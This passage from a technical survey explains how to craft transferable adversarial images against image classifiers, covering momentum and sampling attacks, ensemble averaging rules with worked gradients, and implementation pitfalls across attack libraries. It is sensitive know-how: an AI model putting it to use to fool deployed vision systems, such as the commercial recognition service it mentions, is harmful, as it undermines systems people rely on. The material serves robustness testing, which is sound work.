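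MI-FGSM's advantage over FGSM must therefore come from a better direction. Its advantage over I-FGSM probably comes from both direction and size, but these experiments don't measure how much each contributes. A larger perturbation is also easier to see. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work that found many strong transfer attacks more visible than plain PGD at the same L∞ budget. But better transfer doesn't always require a more visible change, since the 2025 method by Tao and colleagues improved on MI-FGSM's transfer with almost no loss of imperceptibility.

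### Printing and photographing the images

A perturbation tailored to exact pixel values might also fail on its own source model if the image changes slightly. Kurakin and colleagues tested this in their physical-world paper. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped the photos automatically and gave them to the same Inception v3 they had used to craft the attacks.

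Each attack was tested on 102 random images and, separately, on 102 preselected ones. The network labeled every preselected image correctly before the attack and incorrectly, with at least 80% confidence, after it. The last two columns show how often photographing a successfully attacked image restored the correct label. All figures are for ε = 16.

| Attack | Accuracy on attacked files, random images | Accuracy on their photos | Attacks undone, random images | Attacks undone, preselected images |
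| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterated least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the order of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the digital files and the weakest on the photos. FGSM lost almost none of its effectiveness, and the network misclassified nearly two thirds of the photographed FGSM images. Photography caused some errors by itself, since accuracy on the clean images in the FGSM test fell from 85.3% to 79.8%.

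Preselection helped FGSM but hurt both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel changes that a camera destroys. The preselection result supports the overfitting account better than the comparison between attacks does, because FGSM's larger perturbations could also explain the difference between attacks. The samples were small, though. The 12.5% figure comes from only about 50 successful attacks, and at ε = 4 FGSM and I-FGSM differed by less than six percentage points on random images.

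A larger test on 1,000 images used simulated changes instead of a camera. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of successful FGSM and I-FGSM attacks and fewer than 20% of successful least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks.

### Single-source attacks in 2025 and 2026

Many recent attacks look for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. An unseen target network's loss surface resembles the source model's but doesn't match it, so an image at a narrow peak on the source may have a low loss on the target. Suppose one peak has a loss of 10 that falls by 40 per unit of distance, and another has a loss of 7 that falls by 5. If the target's surface is the same but shifted by 0.2, the first image has a loss of 2 there and the second a loss of 6, so the lower, flatter peak transfers better.

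To find flat peaks, these attacks usually compute gradients at several points near the current image and average them before each step. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that purely random points give an unstable average. Their method, GGS, works as follows:

1. Move each pixel value of the current image by a random distance of up to 2ε, in the direction given by the sign of the previous sample's gradient. The first sample uses random signs.
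2. Compute the gradient at that point.
3. Repeat until there are 20 gradients, then add them up and divide by the L1 norm of the sum.
4. Add the result to the running sum from MI-FGSM and take an ordinary sign step from the current image.

The table shows their average results at ε = 16 across the eight networks whose gradients the attacks did not use. Three of these networks had ensemble adversarial training. PGN, a 2023 attack, also samples nearby points and penalises large gradients.

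| Source model | MI-FGSM | PGN | GGS | GGS, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 28.6% | 73.8% | 79.9% | 8.5% |
| Inception v3 | 33.3% | 58.6% | 65.4% | 1.5% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 43.2% | 72.3% | 81.3% | 7.0% |

Most of the improvement over MI-FGSM comes from the sampling itself. With ResNet-50 as the source, random sampling reached 63.7% and the guided version 79.9%. Guiding each sample by the sum of all earlier gradients did worse than random sampling, at 58.8%, perhaps because one bad early sample affects all the later ones. GGS computes 200 gradients for a ten-step attack, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

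Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, warn that the loss can look flat close to the image and still drop sharply just beyond. Their attack, AFA, combines two measures of flatness, how much the loss changes nearby and how large the gradient becomes. With Inception v3 as the source, AFA fooled Inception v4 on 95.2% of images and a ViT-B on 56.7%, compared with 90.5% and 50.7% for PGN.

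The flatness formula probably contributes little to these gains. By itself, it sometimes turned the combined gradient the wrong way after the seventh step, so AFA adds the plain gradients from three more nearby points. With the paper's settings, each flatness term has a weight of about 0.0016, while each of the four plain gradients has a weight of about 1. In practice, AFA mostly averages gradients at nearby points, as GGS does. It uses 20 samples per step with four gradients each, or 800 gradients over ten steps.

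Wang and colleagues' benchmark also shows large gains from a single source model. With ResNet-50 as the source, I-FGSM fooled a vision transformer 7.5% of the time, MI-FGSM 14.5%, and MEF, which looks for flat regions, 68.4%. OPS, which combines random image transformations with random perturbations, reached 90.6%. But newer attacks aren't always better. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averaged 52.7% over all 13 networks, while two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang's group attributes such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

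Networks trained to resist attacks remain harder to fool. The benchmark's adversarially trained network had an error rate of 60.9% under OPS, only about 21 points higher than under FGSM. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that the common test with one ordinary ResNet-50 as the source can overestimate transfer, because high success rates can also result from the choice of source model.

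Targeted transfer from one network is still rare. In Niu's tests, MI-FGSM almost never produced the target class on an unseen network. GGS had its highest success rate, 28.6%, from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, but its rate from Inception v3 to ViT-B was 0.0%. These attacks took only ten steps, whereas Wang and colleagues allow 300 for targeted attacks, so longer runs might do better.

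## Combining several source models in one attack

Crafting a perturbation on several networks at once can also keep it from overfitting to one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced such attacks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using three ResNets, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, and 100 ImageNet photographs that all five networks classified correctly. Images crafted on a single network often made the others misclassify them, but rarely as the target class. A large share of the targeted images crafted on several networks together did transfer with the target class. Some also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, although Liu's group knew nothing about its model or training data.

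### The loop for K source models

An ensemble attack repeats the same steps as an attack on one network, but K source models supply the loss. Each model k has a weight wₖ, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Before each step, the attack computes the gradient as follows:

1. Run all K models on the current image xₜ.
2. Combine their outputs into a single loss J.
3. Backpropagate J to the pixels to get ∇ₓJ.

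The rest of the step is the same as in I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. With K source models, each step takes K forward and K backward passes, so ten steps on three networks take as much computation as 30 steps on one network of the same size.

Most attacks give each of the K source models a weight of 1/K. In their winning untargeted entry to the NIPS 2017 contest, Dong and colleagues weighted seven of the eight networks equally and gave the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

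Source models often need different input sizes. Kurakin and colleagues describe in their account of the contest how Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, put a bilinear scaling layer in front of networks whose input size differed from that of the attacked image. The layer is differentiable, so the attack can compute every model's gradient with respect to the same image. Each model's pixel normalisation should also come after this shared image, so that a single clipping step works for all the models.

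### Three places to average

Line 2 leaves open where to combine the models. Write zₖ for the logits of model k, pₖ(y) for the probability it gives to the correct label, and Jₖ = −log pₖ(y) for its cross-entropy loss. The attack can average in any of three places:

- predictions: J = −log Σ wₖ pₖ(y)
- logits: J = −log q_y, where q = softmax(Σ wₖ zₖ)
- loss: J = Σ wₖ Jₖ

Liu's group averaged the models' predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, Dong's group then proposed averaging their logits or their losses instead. The three rules are equivalent for a single model, but with several models they can move the same pixel in opposite directions.

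For the averaged loss, the gradient is simply the weighted sum of the models' own gradients:

∇J = Σ wₖ ∇Jₖ

For averaged predictions, the chain rule gives −Σ wₖ ∇pₖ(y), divided by Σ wⱼ pⱼ(y). Since Jₖ is −log pₖ(y), the gradient of pₖ(y) is −pₖ(y) ∇Jₖ. Substituting this gives:

∇J = Σ vₖ ∇Jₖ, with vₖ = wₖ pₖ(y) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(y)

This attack uses the same sum but updates the weights at every step. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model still assigns to the correct label, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

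For averaged logits, the gradient is:

∇J = Σₖ wₖ [ −(1 − q_y) ∇zₖ,y + Σ qᵢ ∇zₖ,ᵢ ], with the inner sum over every class i other than y

The factors 1 − q_y and qᵢ are the error of the combined classifier, so they are the same for all K models. With an averaged loss, the corresponding factors are 1 − pₖ(y) and pₖ,ᵢ, so each model's logit gradients are multiplied by that model's own error.

The rules are easier to compare if we separate the size of a model's contribution from its direction. The gradient of Jₖ equals (1 − pₖ(y)) dₖ, where dₖ lowers the correct logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. The table shows the multiplier on dₖ. It leaves out wₖ, as well as any factor common to all models, because the sign function discards common factors.

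| Where the attack averages | Multiplier for model k | If the model is confidently right | If the image thoroughly fools it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 1 − pₖ(y) | near 0 | near 1 |
| Predictions | pₖ(y)(1 − pₖ(y)) | near 0 | near 0 |
| Logits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an untargeted attack, averaging the loss therefore gives the most weight to models that the image already fools and the least to those it doesn't. Averaging predictions favours models near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. Averaging logits weights all models equally, and it also changes dₖ slightly. Under the other two rules, each model raises the wrong classes with the highest probabilities in its own output, whereas with averaged logits all the models raise the same wrong classes in the same proportions.

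Averaging logits has its own weakness, which is that a network's influence depends on the scale of its logits. Multiplying one network's logits by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the average. Adding a constant to all its logits does not change its influence.

### A two-class example

Suppose there are two classes, two source models with equal weights and two pixel values. A model's margin is its logit for the correct class minus its logit for the other class, so a negative margin means the model misclassifies the image. With two classes, dₖ is the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

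Model 1 still classifies the image correctly, with a margin of 4 and therefore a probability of 0.982 for the correct class. Its margin decreases in the direction (1, −1). Model 2 already misclassifies the image, with a margin of −1 and a probability of 0.269 for the correct class. Its margin decreases in the direction (−0.5, 0.8).

| Where the attack averages | Multiplier, model 1 | Multiplier, model 2 | Combined gradient | Step |
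| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.009 | 0.366 | (−0.174, 0.283) | (−, +) |
| Predictions | 0.014 | 0.157 | (−0.064, 0.112) | (−, +) |
| Logits | 0.091 | 0.091 | (0.046, −0.018) | (+, −) |

The multipliers here include the weights and the common factors. With averaged loss or predictions, the attack keeps targeting model 2, which it has already fooled, and a step of 0.1 raises model 1's margin from 4 to 4.2. With averaged logits, the same step lowers model 1's margin from 4 to 3.8 and raises model 2's from −1 to −0.87, so model 2 remains fooled.

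The other two rules differ once model 2's margin is negative enough. At a margin of −4, averaging predictions would also step (+, −), because model 2's multiplier would have shrunk to the same size as model 1's. Averaging the loss would still step (−, +).

This example shows which model each rule mainly targets, but not that averaging logits succeeds. If the gradients stayed constant, model 2 would classify the image correctly again after each pixel value had moved by a total of 0.77, while model 1 would not fail until the movement reached 2. The two directions are also nearly opposite, so the models conflict more than usual. Liu's group found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal. A step that helps fool one model then has little effect on the others, so an averaged loss would mostly leave the unfooled models unchanged rather than make them harder to fool.

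A source model can be so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to exactly zero, in which case it contributes nothing to the gradient of an averaged loss. Averaging the logits instead preserves the model's contribution, as long as the combined classifier is less confident.

### Untargeted tests

Dong's group compared the three rules on four ordinary ImageNet networks. They held out one network at a time and crafted images on the other three with equal weights, at ε = 16 and with ten steps for the iterative attacks. These are the success rates on the network they held out:

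| Held-out network | I-FGSM, logits | I-FGSM, predictions | I-FGSM, loss | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, predictions | MI-FGSM, loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 72.1% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 52.4% | 50.2% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 54.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 43.5% | 41.0% | 40.1% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

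Averaging logits was best in all eight comparisons, and also in the four with single-step FGSM, where it led by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Averaging the loss was usually worst. Dong and colleagues explain this by saying that logits carry more detailed information about a network's output than probabilities do. The shared error term is a more specific explanation, and their white-box results fit it. With Inception v3 held out, I-FGSM succeeded against its own three sources on 99.7% of images when it averaged logits but on only 93.8% when it averaged the loss. An attack that keeps pushing models it has already fooled would fail to fool some of the others. With ResNet v2-152 held out, however, averaging predictions did 0.2 to 0.3 points better on the sources than averaging logits.

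The choice of rule matters less than using momentum or using several source models. Averaged over the four held-out networks, MI-FGSM with the worst rule reached 72.6%, compared with 57.8% for I-FGSM with the best. For every held-out network, MI-FGSM with averaged loss beat the best single source by at least ten points.

A later test on newer networks gave the same result. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) crafted images with ten-step MI-FGSM on ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet, then tested them on two other convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. Averaging logits had a success rate of 82.3%, compared with 72.4% and 73.5% for the other two rules. The paper attributes this to a stronger gradient, but a sign step ignores the gradient's overall strength, so the difference must come from how much each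 model contributes relative to the others.

The same experiment also tested using the models in turn, one per step, instead of averaging them. *Bag of Tricks* calls this the longitudinal strategy. It reached 85.2%, and 87.8% when the order of the models was random. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, lists it as a separate method and notes that it needs much less computation per step. Its success is less surprising given the multipliers, because under this strategy a confidently correct model counts as much as a fooled one. In plain I-FGSM, every step has the same size whichever model supplies the gradient. In MI-FGSM as Dong's group defined it, L1 normalisation gives each model's gradient the same total size before it enters the running sum.

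Averaging logits has become a common default for untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged logits with equal weights when testing their AFA attack on pairs of source models. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) gives formulas for averaging losses and for averaging logits, and chooses the second method for its simplicity and effectiveness.

### Targeted tests

The ranking is different for targeted attacks. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) prefer to average the loss, partly because object detectors and segmentation networks may have no comparable logits or probabilities to average, but they all have a loss.

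The supplement to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* compares averaging the source models' losses, predictions, and logits. In targeted attacks on VGG-19 with 20 source models and 100 images, averaging the losses fooled the target at least as often as averaging predictions or logits. The supplement contrasts this result with Dong's finding.

Cai's attack starts from equal weights but then queries the target and adjusts them, so most of the comparison doesn't concern pure transfer. Cai's test also differs from Dong's in using a sample a tenth of the size and a single target model.

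The loss function also differs. Cai's group mainly used a margin loss, which is the largest other logit minus the target class's logit, with a floor at −κ. Its gradient doesn't depend on a model's confidence until the target class leads by κ, so every model has equal weight up to that point and none after it. Averaging these losses is therefore much like averaging logits, but leaving out the models that the attack has already fooled. However, the supplement reports similar results with cross-entropy, so the margin loss may not be the whole explanation.

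The most important difference is probably whether the attack is targeted. A targeted attack minimises −log pₖ(target), so under an averaged loss the multiplier for model k is 1 − pₖ(target). This is large for models the attack has not yet fooled and small for models that already output the target class, the reverse of the untargeted case.

In the two-class example, the attacker could target the wrong class by minimising its loss, instead of maximising the loss of the correct class. Averaging the loss then gives multipliers of 0.491 for model 1 and 0.134 for model 2, and a step of (+, −). Averaging logits still gives a step of (+, −). Only averaging predictions still gives (−, +).

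With 1,000 classes, averaging predictions has a worse problem because the target class can start with a very low probability. In one of Cai's tests, the target classes began with an average probability of about 0.000009. Suppose one source model gives the target class a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.0001. Averaging predictions multiplies each model's weight by its probability, so the second model receives 0.05% of the total weight, even though it is further from predicting the target class. Averaging the loss keeps both weights at one half.

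Team FatFingers, which came third in the targeted track of the NIPS 2017 contest, compared averaging the models' losses with averaging their predictions in targeted attacks. Averaging losses did better for a given number of steps. The comparison didn't include averaging logits, so the evidence for targeted attacks is clear only against averaging predictions. A tester with enough computation should try both averaging losses and averaging logits.

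The choice of loss can also change the ranking in an untargeted attack. For such attacks, Liu's group maximised log(1 − p(y)) instead of cross-entropy. The gradient of this function is p(y) times d, so models that still classify the image correctly get the most weight. Averaging it over the two models in the example would give the step (+, −). None of the comparisons above includes this averaged loss, but it takes no more computation than averaged cross-entropy.

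### The CAAD 2018 attack and its Jensen bound

Liu, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe an entry that came fifth in the targeted track of a later contest. It averages the loss of six source models with equal weights. Four are ordinary networks, namely Inception v3, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and Inception-ResNet v2. The other two are an adversarially trained Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training. The update is:

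xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign((1/K) Σ sₜ,ₖ ∇Jₖ(xₜ, y_target)))

The switch sₜ,ₖ is 1 if model k takes part in step t and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can fix the number of steps for each model in advance, or drop a model when its loss is small enough. The switch is there because adversarially trained networks take many more steps to fool than ordinary ones, so an attack with limited computation shouldn't divide it equally among all six models.

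FatFingers had used the same switch, the same averaged loss and the same justification a year earlier. Its printed update formula adds the step and uses the correct label, which would make the attack untargeted, so the 2018 version is the better one to implement.

In a targeted attack, the switch mainly saves computation. A model with a loss of 0.1 gives the target class a probability of about 0.90, so its multiplier is already only about 0.10, and dropping the model barely changes the direction of the step.

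An untargeted attack with averaged loss would gain more from dropping fooled models, because they have the largest multipliers. Removing model 2 from the two-class example changes the step from (−, +) to (+, −). Huang's untargeted entry in 2017 did something similar. He noticed that undefended networks usually failed after three or four steps and that keeping them longer brought little benefit, so he chose by trial and error which networks to use at each step. A dropped model can start classifying the image correctly again while the attack works on the others, so the attack should keep checking that model's predictions, which takes only a forward pass.

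Both entries justify the averaged loss with Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Reversing the sign gives:

−log Σ wₖ pₖ ≤ −Σ wₖ log pₖ

The left side is the loss of the averaged predictions and the right side is the averaged loss, both for the same class. In the two-class example, they are 0.469 and 0.666 for the correct label. According to the entries, the left side is hard to optimise because it couples the networks inside the logarithm, so an attack should minimise the right side, which is an upper bound on the left.

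For a targeted attack, the argument holds to this extent. If the upper bound, which is the average of the source models' losses, is small, then the loss of the averaged predictions is at least as small. A small enough bound also guarantees that the attack succeeds on every source model. With six equally weighted models, an average loss below (log 2)/6, or about 0.116, keeps each model's loss below log 2, so all six give the target class a probability above one half.

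But the inequality shows only that minimising the averaged loss is safe, not that it works better than minimising the loss of the averaged predictions directly. Coupling is a problem only because it multiplies each model's gradient by pₖ(target), which is tiny for the models the attack is furthest from fooling.

For an untargeted attack, the bound guarantees nothing, because raising an upper bound on a loss doesn't necessarily raise the loss. Suppose model 1 still gives the correct label a probability of 0.982, while the attack has reduced model 2's probability to one in a million. The averaged loss is then 6.92, just above the level at which a single network with 1,000 classes must misclassify the image. But the loss of the averaged predictions is only 0.71, and reducing model 2's probability further would have almost no effect on it. To raise it substantially, the attack must lower model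 1's probability.

The averaged loss is also an upper bound on the loss of the averaged logits. Averaging logits is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescaling it to add up to 1, which gives:

J_logits = J_loss + log Σᵢ Πₖ (pₖ,ᵢ)^wₖ

The sum of the geometric means can't exceed 1, so the last term is never positive. In the example, the loss of the averaged logits is 0.201. Jensen's inequality therefore equally supports replacing either of the other two rules with the averaged loss in a targeted attack, but it supports neither replacement in an untargeted attack.

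### Averaging before taking the sign

In all three rules, the attack combines the models before taking the sign. Taking the sign of each model's gradient and then averaging the signs is a different attack. If three models have gradients of 9, −1 and −1 for one pixel value, their average is 2.33 and the pixel value goes up. The average of their signs is −1/3, so the pixel value goes down by a third of a step. In the two-class example, the models' signs cancel and the image doesn't change.

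*TREND* (2020), a paper on designing robust ensembles, argues for averaging the signs of the models' gradients instead of the gradients themselves. When the gradients are averaged, one model's gradient often dominates, especially at small ε, a problem the paper calls gradient domination. Averaging the signs gives every model equal weight at each pixel value. *TREND* also describes a stricter version that changes a pixel value only if all the models' gradients have the same sign there.

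Averaging the signs of the models' gradients shortens the step for pixel values on which the models disagree. With α = ε/T, these pixel values can't reach the edge of the budget, so the attack needs a larger α or a second sign function after the averaging. The second sign function makes the direction for each pixel value a majority vote among the models.

### When the target is itself an ensemble

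When the target model combines several networks and the attacker has all of them, the attack should use the target's own averaging rule, because the combined output determines whether the attack succeeds.

Three two-class networks might have margins (the correct class's logit minus the other's) of 1.5, 1.5 and −5 on an image. The average margin is −0.67, so a classifier that averages their logits gets the image wrong. Their probabilities for the correct class are 0.818, 0.818 and 0.007, which average 0.547, so a classifier that averages probabilities gets it right. An attack that averaged logits and stopped at its first apparent success would stop before it fooled the second classifier.

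In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers that average the probabilities of two or four CIFAR-10 networks. They treated each ensemble as one differentiable model and attacked it at ε = 8. An ensemble of two ordinarily trained networks kept 38% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD, compared with 9% for a single network. The ensemble's accuracy was only 2% after 500 steps, so it had appeared robust because the attack was stopped too soon.

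They also worried that the softmax in each network might hide useful gradients. Their best ensemble consisted of four networks adversarially trained as one model, and they attacked it with losses that avoid the softmax by using each network's logit margin. The attacks used the average of the four losses, the largest of them, or the loss of one network chosen at random at each step. The average worked best. A random network was almost as good with enough steps, and the largest loss was clearly worse. With the average, the strongest attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 49.7%, compared with 52% under 20-step PGD on the averaged probabilities. The stronger attack also ran for more steps, so the change of loss may account for only part of the difference.

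They also tested a version of the ensemble that averaged logits instead of probabilities, and attacked those averaged logits directly, so the attack matched the classifier exactly and involved no softmax. Accuracy was 48.7% under attack and 86.4% on clean images, compared with 87.6% on clean images for the original ensemble. The similar results make it less likely that the softmax had made the original ensemble look much more robust than it was. A tester should therefore start with an attack that combines the models the same way the target does, but should also attack the averaged margins and count an image as broken if either attack succeeds on the real classifier.

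An ensemble that classifies by majority vote has no usable gradient. The vote changes only when one of the networks changes its answer, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports that the only existing way to attack such a classifier was to replace the vote with summed logits, and develops three further techniques. An attack that succeeds on the summed logits can still fail against the vote. With the three networks above, the summed logits give the wrong class, but two of the three networks still vote for the correct one.

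## What the ensemble attack becomes with one network, and how to test code with it

With a single source model, an ensemble attack should produce the same image as the ordinary attack on that model. A tester can check new code by comparing the two images. If they differ by more than rounding error, either the code has a bug or the two runs used different settings.

### One network with a weight of 1

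Setting K = 1 and w₁ = 1 in the three averaging rules gives:

- predictions: J = −log(1 · p₁(y)) = J₁
- logits: J = −log softmax(1 · z₁)_y = −log p₁(y) = J₁
- loss: J = 1 · J₁ = J₁

All three are the same function of the image, so they have the same gradient everywhere. The rest of the loop is the same as in I-FGSM. If two attacks have the same image before a step, they compute the same gradient, then move and clip the image in the same way, so they have the same image after the step. Both start from the clean image, so by induction their outputs are the same after any number of steps.

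The update Liu and colleagues used at CAAD 2018 steps against the sign of (1/K) Σ sₜ,ₖ ∇Jₖ(xₜ, y_target), and it reduces in the same way. With K = 1 and the switch sₜ,₁ at 1 in every step, only ∇J₁ remains, which gives the paper's formula for the iterated attack on one network. The sum printed in the paper runs from k = 0 to the number of models, which gives one term too many. Code that copied those limits would need two networks when the tester supplied one. The factor 1/K never affects the step, because dividing a number by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

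With one network, the Jensen bound becomes an equality because both sides are −log p₁(y_target). With several, the two sides are equal only if every network with a positive weight gives the target class the same probability. Averaging predictions and averaging losses then give the same gradient at that image, but that gradient is still a weighted average of different networks' gradients, so equality doesn't show that the attack has reduced to one network.

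An ensemble of K identical copies of a network is equivalent to a single copy. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of K equal probabilities, logits or losses is the original value.

The other special cases remove momentum or repetition. All of them assume a start from the clean image.

| Setting | What it removes | Attack that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K = 1 with weight 1, or K identical copies | the averaging | MI-FGSM on one network |
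| μ = 0 | past gradients | I-FGSM on the same source models |
| T = 1 and α = ε | repetition and momentum | FGSM on the same source models |
| K = 1 and μ = 0 | averaging and past gradients | I-FGSM on one network |
| K = 1, T = 1 and α = ε | all three | FGSM on one network |

At μ = 0 the running sum in MI-FGSM is the current gradient divided by its L1 norm, which is positive, so the sum has the same sign as the gradient. With T = 1 the value of μ makes no difference, because the sum of past gradients starts at zero. Some methods that adapt the models' weights during the attack don't reduce to I-FGSM, so they need a different reference run.

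### When a leftover weight changes the attack

If a tester removes all but one source model and forgets to reset its weight w, any positive w doesn't affect the attack when the ensemble averages losses or predictions. Averaging losses multiplies the gradient by w, which doesn't change its sign, and in MI-FGSM the L1 normalisation removes w before the gradient is added to the running sum. Averaging predictions gives the loss −log w − log p₁(y), where the constant −log w has zero gradient.

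Averaged logits are different. The network's logits become w · z₁, which is the same as running softmax at a temperature of 1/w. The gradient is:

∇J = w Σ qᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), with q = softmax(w · z₁) and the sum over every class i other than y

With two classes, the sum has one term and its multiplier is positive, so w can't change the sign. With three or more classes, w changes how much each wrong class counts relative to the others, because qᵢ/qⱼ = exp(w(zᵢ − zⱼ)).

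Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. Raising one pixel value by one unit doesn't change the first logit, raises the second by 1 and lowers the third by 4.

| Weight | q for the two wrong classes | Gradient | Step | Loss now | Loss after raising the value by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.117 and 0.016 | +0.054 | up | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| 1/2 | 0.245 and 0.090 | −0.058 | down | 0.408 | 0.404 |

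The last two columns give the recomputed loss, which confirms the signs. The direction changes at a weight of (log 4)/2, or about 0.69. A tester who deletes one model from an equally weighted pair leaves the other with a weight of 1/2. Most networks in the winning untargeted entry by Dong and colleagues had a weight of 1/7.25, so running one alone without resetting its weight would mean a temperature of 7.25.

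The altered attack isn't necessarily weaker. If the logits in the example stay linear, the network first makes an error when the pixel value has risen by 2 or fallen by 1. With a budget of 1.5, the attack with weight 1 fails and the attack with weight 1/2 succeeds.

As w approaches zero, every wrong class counts equally, and the direction approaches that of the RCE loss, which is the average logit minus the correct logit. At a large w, only the highest wrong logit matters, as in a margin loss. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) derives a similar limit for targeted attacks. At a high temperature T, the cross-entropy gradient is about 1/T times the gradient of a loss that raises the target's logit, and taking the sign removes the factor of 1/T. The derivation assumes that the final layer's weight vectors for all the classes sum to nearly zero.

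*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) plotted the logits for one MNIST digit under FGSM perturbations of different sizes. The direction that led to an error reversed between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 for a binarized network, whose weights take only two values, but not for full-precision networks.

Testers also rescale logits on purpose. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) examined defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network at a high temperature and runs it at 1. This multiplies the logits by the training temperature, so the gradient usually rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and FGSM fails. Dividing the logits by that temperature restores the gradient. Croce and Hein divided the logits of one CIFAR-10 defence by 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD had little effect. Rescaling alone gave a much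 more accurate estimate of robustness. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) also uses one scaling factor per network. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and Su (2025) derive a factor meant to minimise floating-point error.

The scale of the logits is therefore a setting to choose and report. Code that averages logits should divide the remaining weights by their sum whenever it drops a model, even partway through an attack.

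### When the only model is switched off

If the switch turns off the only model, the gradient is zero and the image stops changing. If the switch follows a schedule fixed in advance, the attack can resume when the switch turns the model back on. If the switch turns the model off whenever the loss is small, the attack never resumes, because the loss stays small while the image is unchanged. In a targeted attack, the image may already fool the network by then, but I-FGSM would use the remaining steps to lower the loss further, so the two attacks produce different images.

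Momentum complicates this, because MI-FGSM divides the gradient by its size. The MI-FGSM code in Torchattacks divides by the mean absolute gradient without adding a small constant, so a gradient of all zeros gives 0/0, which is NaN ("not a number"). The NaN stays in the running sum, even with a decay factor μ of 0, because zero times NaN is NaN. ARES, another attack library, adds 10⁻¹⁶ to the norm, so a zero gradient adds nothing to the sum. But with μ = 1 the old sum doesn't decay, so the attack keeps stepping in its last direction after the model is switched off. Both problems can also occur when no model is switched off, if a very confident network's gradient rounds to zero.

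### Matching the settings of two libraries

The names BIM and PGD help only partly in choosing a reference run, because libraries differ in whether PGD uses a random start by default. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* and Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* both treat BIM as PGD without a random start. CleverHans uses one class for both attacks, with a random start unless the user turns it off. In Captum, a PyTorch library, PGD has no random start by default, which makes it BIM.

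Turning off the random start may not be enough to make a library's PGD match its BIM. By default, Foolbox's BIM takes 10 steps of 0.2ε and its PGD takes 40 steps of ε/30, so the steps add up to 2ε and 1.33ε. In Torchattacks, BIM and PGD have the same default budget, step size and number of steps, so of these settings only the random start needs changing. Torchattacks' MI-FGSM also uses steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, where Dong's rule would give 0.8/255.

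Older code can differ more. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) warned in *Foolbox* that implementations of the same attack often differ in many details. Their first version searched for the step size that gave the smallest successful perturbation, so its output won't match a run with a fixed step size.

The SecML-Torch tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* compares three implementations of one attack, with the random start off, ε = 0.1 and ten steps of 0.02. These are also Foolbox's default settings for BIM at that ε.

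Labels need the same care, because CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox use the network's predicted label when the tester supplies none. If the network already misclassifies the image, the attack differs from one that uses the correct label.

Differences in input processing are another common cause of mismatches. Torchattacks expects pixel values between 0 and 1 and recommends putting normalisation in a layer inside the model. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox takes the mean and divisor as an argument and applies them itself, so passing them for a model that already has a normalisation layer would normalise the input twice. Resizing can also cause a mismatch. If the ensemble code works on a 224-pixel image and enlarges it for a network that takes 299, while the reference attacks the 299-pixel image directly, the two runs optimise different sets of pixel values. Using the same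 wrapped model in both runs avoids this.

The network must also be in prediction mode. In training mode, dropout switches off random units on every pass, and batch normalisation makes an image's output depend on the other images in its batch. With dropout on, copies of the same network give different outputs because each copy switches off its own random units.

### Telling rounding from a fault

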